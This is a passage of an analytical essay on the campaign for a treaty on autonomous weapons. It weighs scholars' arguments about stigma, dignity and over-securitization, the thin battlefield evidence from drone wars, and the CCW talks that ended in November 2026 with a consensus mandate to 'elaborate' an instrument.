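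Crootof partly agrees. She notes that many people credit the Mine Ban Treaty with increasing the stigma against mines, and that military manuals now tend to call biological weapons unlawful because they are indiscriminate, not because a treaty forbids them. A ban can therefore help create some of the conditions on her list. It is harder to see how a treaty could make violations visible, and stigma works only if someone can identify the offender. Outsiders were unable to determine how independently a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea could operate.

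The history of submarines also suggests that public support is not enough. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for limits on submarines and about 4,000 defending their free use. In 1936 governments agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. No major navy followed the rule in the Second World War. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons have more in common with submarines than with blinding lasers.

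Ideally, she writes, states would negotiate a new framework convention, with protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, also favors regulation and uses the CCW's amended landmine protocol of 1996 as its example. That protocol is an awkward model because its weakness led governments to negotiate the Ottawa treaty.

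### A sound aim with a borrowed strategy

Elvira Rosert, who wrote the IFSH brief on voting in the CCW, and Frank Sauer, a member of Sharkey's committee, both support a treaty. But in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they say campaigners rely too much on the argument that worked against mines, which is that the weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants. They agree that present and foreseeable machines cannot do this reliably. But a campaign that makes this its main objection will lose that objection once engineers build a machine that can. Governments could also answer it by allowing autonomous weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas. The objection also implies that letting a machine kill soldiers is acceptable.

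Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so letting it decide to kill reduces the victim to a data point. This wrongs a soldier as much as a civilian, and better sensors would not change that. Some critics find dignity too vague, but Rosert and Sauer reply that the law of war already depends on vague ideas, including the idea of a civilian. Some also object that the dead are equally dead whoever killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that a society that no longer has to bear the moral burden of killing may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

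The dignity argument is more persuasive about what autonomous weapons do to societies than about what they do to victims. An artillery crew may know nothing about the people its shells kill, and few people think that this alone makes artillery unlawful. Campaigners opposed mines for many reasons, but they seldom argued that a mine's fuse offended the dignity of the soldier who stepped on it. Supporters of the dignity argument still have to explain how much human involvement is enough.

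They also expect the argument about dignity to persuade the public, and cite surveys in which 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to artificial intelligence. Crootof had already questioned the American survey because its question described robots that choose targets and fire with no human "in the loop", without mentioning that programmers might restrict what the robots could attack.

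In 2020 the same two scholars compared the Campaign with the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They looked at how activists in each campaign described the weapon, whom they recruited and pressured, and which forum they chose. Recruiting allies, supplying expertise and raising awareness had worked in all three cases. Describing the weapon as the earlier campaigns had done worked less well for autonomous weapons, and the scholars also had doubts about the forum.

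Their explanation is that autonomy is a function, not a category of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any tank, ship or aircraft, and operators can switch it on for one task and off for another. From the outside, an autonomous machine may look exactly like a remote-controlled one. Autonomous weapons also leave no typical injury. Campaigners could photograph a missing leg or describe a burnt retina, but a person shot by an autonomous gun has an ordinary bullet wound.

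They therefore recommended a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a type of weapon. Negotiators would not need to list forbidden machines, and the duty would apply to weapons not yet invented. However, both of the earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether failed campaigns had used the same methods. The authors said they could not tell which parts of a strategy mattered most.

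The Campaign had already begun to move in this direction with its 2019 proposal, and Rosert and Sauer welcomed the change. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to the Campaign's early years. Support then widened, as they would have expected, but it does not include the states with the most advanced weapons.

### Whether the stigma backfired

Solovyeva and Hynek go further and argue that the Campaign's success in frightening people has helped its opponents. They call this "over-securitization", by which they mean presenting an issue as so urgent and threatening that the claims become imprecise and easy to dismiss.

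They blame two habits. One is that too many people speak for the cause. Scientists, companies, officials, journalists and activists have all joined in, and they contradict one another. Amnesty International described killer robots as weapons that kill and injure people, while Human Rights Watch's definition included machines that attack only equipment. The Dutch peace group PAX said killer robots did not yet exist, while another campaigning website said they were already here.

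The other habit is linking the weapons to existing fears, such as weapons of mass destruction, biased algorithms or a revolt by intelligent machines. News stories often carried pictures from the *Terminator* films. The Campaign had said at its launch that killer robots were nothing like the Terminator, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that he had "failed miserably" to get journalists to stop using the image.

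Opponents used the confusion. In 2017 Russia told the CCW that the main problem was a lack of working examples, and the next year China asked to discuss technical characteristics first. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, mocked activists for evoking Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

This does not show that a calmer campaign would have done better. Governments that want a weapon will use whatever argument is available, and the three that Solovyeva and Hynek quote all had military reasons to resist a treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek chose statements to illustrate their theory, and had no similar campaign without the frightening language to compare with this one. They also saw no substantial change in the Campaign's message over its first decade, overlooking the change of 2019. They propose instead an expert debate that aims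 for the least that everyone can accept, but government experts in the CCW have held such a debate since 2017 without producing a treaty.

### Evidence from the battlefield

Much of this argument dates from a time when both sides treated autonomous weapons as a future problem. In November 2026, Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* the growing deployment of these weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa.

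The word "drone" covers very different machines. Many are remotely piloted by someone who watches a video feed, chooses the target and steers the aircraft into it. On others, the pilot picks a target and software completes the approach, which helps if the enemy jams the radio link. These resemble the "fire-and-forget" missiles that armies have used for years, since a person still selects what to attack. Only a drone that searches an area and chooses a target itself is an autonomous weapon in the sense that concerns the Campaign.

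Public evidence that armies use this last kind against people is still thin, and neither the UN nor the Red Cross has confirmed such use. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that such drones had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, and newspapers wrote that one had hunted down a person. The manufacturer replied that a person always stays in control of the drone's attacks. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that it is hard to establish afterwards which mode a drone was in.

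The wars of 2025 and 2026 have done less to answer the "no victims" objection than their scale might suggest. Drones have killed many people, but campaigners would have to prove that a machine selected a particular victim, and the records that could prove it usually belong to the army that launched the drone. With landmines, the victim's wound was itself evidence of the weapon that caused it. If autonomous weapons are defined broadly, they may have had victims for decades. Crootof notes that the Aegis system may have played a part when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and navies continued to use it.

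Armies do not need that kind of proof to decide that autonomy is useful, because they can see that a jammed drone misses its target and that a pilot can fly only a limited number of drones at once. Fighting is therefore likely to strengthen the objection based on military value before it produces the evidence that campaigners lack. Russia blocked formal negotiations in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), although it had opposed a treaty long before it had the experience of this war.

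Wider use also makes a pre-emptive ban harder to achieve and makes mines a closer precedent than lasers. But governments banned mines when the harm was obvious and the military need seemed to be shrinking, whereas the need for autonomous weapons appears to be growing and their harm remains hard to prove. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco calls weapons that use artificial intelligence "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore", and thinks governments may act only after a catastrophe.

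## Whether to negotiate outside the UN convention and without the major powers

Supporters of a landmine ban gave up on the CCW after one failed Review Conference, and supporters of a cluster munitions ban did the same ten years later. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, and three Review Conferences, in 2016, 2021 and 2026, have ended without opening treaty negotiations. By the example of the earlier campaigns, supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty should have left the CCW long ago.

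### Why campaigners stayed

Supporters of a binding agreement came closest to leaving the UN convention after its Review Conference in December 2021. Most states at the conference wanted such an agreement, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, and the conference told its expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Farge reported in *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* that Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN.

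The political scientist Charli Carpenter thought the failure would help the campaigners. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, she argued that they had never expected to win over the states with a veto and had come to recruit supporters. Only a government can host and pay for a treaty conference, so campaigners first had to find willing governments, and the CCW brought together the diplomats who deal with inhumane weapons. At side events and over coffee, activists made allies and learned their opponents' arguments. In her view, a public veto also discredited the states that used it and gave the others a reason to go elsewhere.

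Carpenter gave several reasons why this was taking longer than it had with mines. The pandemic had reduced the informal contact that recruitment depends on. The harm was still speculative, and no major power was backing a pre-emptive ban. Activists also disagreed about their main objection to the weapons.

She was confident that the next treaty talks would not be in Geneva, but the expert group met there again within three months. Her argument is also hard to test, because any failed conference can be counted as a useful way to recruit supporters. The number of supporters grew a great deal after 2021, as she would have expected, but no government offered to host a treaty conference.

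### The two ways out

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) made the fullest case for negotiating outside the UN convention. By then the consensus rule was holding up even routine business. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda, saying that sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine prevented its delegates from travelling. The dispute used up two of the meeting's five days, and the group spent the other three in informal sessions. In July, Russia and India interrupted a campaigner's comments on the draft report, arguing that civil society had no right to comment on it.

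Human Rights Watch compared two alternatives. One is a stand-alone process like those of Ottawa and Oslo, in which a few governments invite all the others that share their aim. The other is a process through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2016, 123 states voted there to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted a treaty the following July with one abstention. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, which would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule.

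| | CCW | Stand-alone process | General Assembly process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Mines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | Nuclear weapons, 2017 |
| Who can start it | All parties, by consensus | Any willing group of governments | A majority of UN members |
| Who negotiates | All parties | States that endorse the aim | Any UN member |
| How the text is settled | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails |
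| Role of campaigners | Present, but states can challenge their right to speak | Present throughout, almost on a par with states | Shut out of the final drafting sessions |

Human Rights Watch attributed the success of all three treaties to a shared aim, voting, an early deadline and wide participation. The shared aim probably mattered most, because it meant that no full participant in the Ottawa and Oslo processes was arguing against having a treaty. Oslo's organisers also refused to use bracketed texts, the UN practice of printing every rival wording in square brackets until states agree on one.

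The report also answered governments that were reluctant to leave the CCW. Some feared that a treaty made outside the UN would lack authority. Human Rights Watch replied that in 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members and the CCW 126, and that the UN secretary-general administers both the mine and cluster munitions treaties. Others worried about seeming to sabotage talks they had long supported. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the CCW's 2019 guiding principles describe the convention as "an appropriate framework" for the issue, which does not rule out others.

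Some governments also wanted the countries that make the weapons to take part. More than half of the states with stocks of cluster munitions had joined the Oslo Process, along with two thirds of the producers and users. The nuclear ban is a less encouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. Human Rights Watch considered their absence an advantage because it removed the opposition to strong terms, but those terms do not bind any state that has nuclear weapons.

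### The case for voting inside the CCW

In their 2020 comparison of the three earlier campaigns, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the UN convention yet. Research on how international norms spread suggests that a new rule needs the support of about a third of all states, some of them influential, before the rest begin to follow. Only 30 states then supported a ban on autonomous weapons, most of them in the Global South. Sweden and France had also led the effort on blinding lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but no government had taken that role for autonomous weapons.

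They proposed changing the CCW instead. It decides by consensus only out of habit, so supporters could press for a majority vote. If that succeeded, the convention would become useful for other weapons too. The major powers would still be taking part, and would find it harder to dismiss the result as the work of outsiders.

However, supporters of majority voting would first have to outvote the states that benefit from consensus, and many governments that want a treaty also value their own veto. A majority vote would not bind the states that lost, because each state decides for itself whether to accept a CCW protocol. The United States and Russia could therefore stay out of a protocol adopted by majority as easily as they stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty.

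### The autumn of 2026

The expert group's mandate, agreed in 2023, was to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to begin negotiations. In March 2026 Le Poidevin reported the chair's warning that the talks were entering a crucial phase, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). A year after Brazil's announcement, more than 70 countries considered the text good enough to begin negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

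The group finished in the early hours of 5 September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for a decision at the Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked in August for that conference to open negotiations, so the Campaign was still focusing mainly on the CCW.

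Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed a mandate for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's newsletter on the talks is published by Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

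On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled immediately when Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal session. Even so, halfway through the week the Campaign counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding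 instrument on autonomous weapons*). About a dozen wanted to finish it within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, square brackets surrounded all its operative parts. On Friday afternoon somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions during the night. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

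Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, both phrases were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

### A step forward or a failure

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, presented this as progress. He told reporters that the parties had agreed to start work on an international instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the talks to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

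The three mandates give this view some support. The expert group was to work on "possible measures" after 2021 and "elements of an instrument" after 2023, and it now has to work on the instrument itself. It also has a two-year timetable, which campaigners had long asked for. A government that wants a treaty can cite these changes when the talks resume.

But the mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, so it could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Because decisions require consensus, any party can still keep it from becoming a protocol. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had asked states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". The outcome did not meet that demand, and the Campaign criticised it for not setting "a clear path towards a legally binding instrument".

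Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, went further. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the decision "an empty agreement" and urged governments to "take the issue elsewhere". Løvold reached the same conclusion. Before the conference began, both had wanted a treaty, as had the Campaign, so their disappointment was predictable. But their description of the mandate is accurate. Thöni himself acknowledged that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

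The United States and Russia say that existing law is sufficient. Both have preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. At the expert group's meeting in July 2022, they and India argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that such weapons cannot panic, and Cuba replied that a human capacity for panic might be a good thing. The United States and Russia are also reluctant to limit a technology they already have and expect to need in war.

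### Whether a separate process is now possible

No government appears to have announced a separate process in the two weeks after the conference. Rauf thought an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons would depend on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produced anything and, if they did not, whether the treaty's supporters were willing to act.

Rosert and Sauer's condition about numbers now seems met. According to Løvold, 130 countries have indicated support for a treaty, about two thirds of all states and far more than backed a ban when the Ottawa and Oslo processes began. The supporters are also more varied than in 2020. The group of seven includes three European Union members, and Stop Killer Robots noted that some of the countries behind Brazil's statement had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

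These figures may overstate the support for leaving the CCW. The resolution of 29 October asked the CCW to negotiate, so a government could vote for it without intending to join talks elsewhere. The roughly 70 countries ready to negotiate on the existing text are a better guide to who might attend talks outside it, but they too made their offer within the CCW. In 1996, by contrast, Axworthy addressed governments that had already come to Ottawa to plan a ban.

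The condition about leadership is only partly met. In September The Express Tribune (2026) quoted Lex International as naming Brazil, Ireland and Norway as the countries leading the effort to start negotiations. Norway had stood aside in the Campaign's early years. But all three were trying to persuade the CCW to negotiate. Leading a separate process would mean hosting conferences, paying for poorer countries to attend and accepting a quarrel with Washington, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Negotiating in the General Assembly would spare any one country much of this burden, and the vote of 163 to 5 suggests that a majority there is within reach.

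The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028. The CCW offered supporters of a ban nothing comparable in 1996 or 2006, so they had little to lose by leaving. A separate process could run alongside the new talks, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2022, but governments that have just agreed to the mandate might not want to be seen abandoning it.

### What a treaty without the major powers can achieve

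Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the UN convention. Campaigners reply that the Mine Ban Treaty has worked without them. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in 2015 that the treaty has a social power that leads even non-members to comply. When most countries have renounced a weapon, a government that still uses it has to explain itself to its allies and its own public.

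The Ottawa treaty has a strong record among its members. By 2022 they had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch, and the number of new victims had fallen significantly. Members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, and nobody had reported any of them using the weapon since the treaty was adopted. Many of the 47 countries that had stocks but had not joined were phasing them out. That last change is harder to credit to the treaty, since armies also retire old weapons for other reasons.

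American policy on landmines has shifted with changes of administration and with wars. In 2022 the Biden administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea, which brought the United States close to the treaty's terms, though it did not join. It then sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an end to the geographical limit. The stigma against mines seems to have restrained the United States when it had little use for them, but much less once an ally needed them.

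The withdrawals are a more serious problem, because these governments had accepted the ban in law. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. All five countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. They were no longer willing to go without mines while their most likely enemy kept them.

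Ukraine, which is still a member, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. That rule was meant to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

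Campaigners can answer that more than 150 countries have stayed in the landmine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Tegmark argues that disarmament has succeeded before when states were very hostile to each other. Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty remains the best way to influence governments outside it, and that waiting for them to agree only gives their engineers more time. World Politics Review had made a similar case about the nuclear ban. Carpenter suggested that the ban might have helped bring about a joint declaration by the five main nuclear powers in January 2022 that nobody can win a nuclear war. The evidence for this link is slight, since American and Soviet leaders had used almost the same words in 1985.

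If a hostile neighbour stayed outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, members would face the same pressure to leave as under the mine ban, and probably more, because armies expect autonomy to be so useful. The kind of treaty the Campaign now wants might withstand that pressure better than a total ban. It would let members keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones as long as people stayed in control, so a threatened government would have less to gain by leaving. The government would still have to give up autonomous weapons that target people, even if its neighbour did not.
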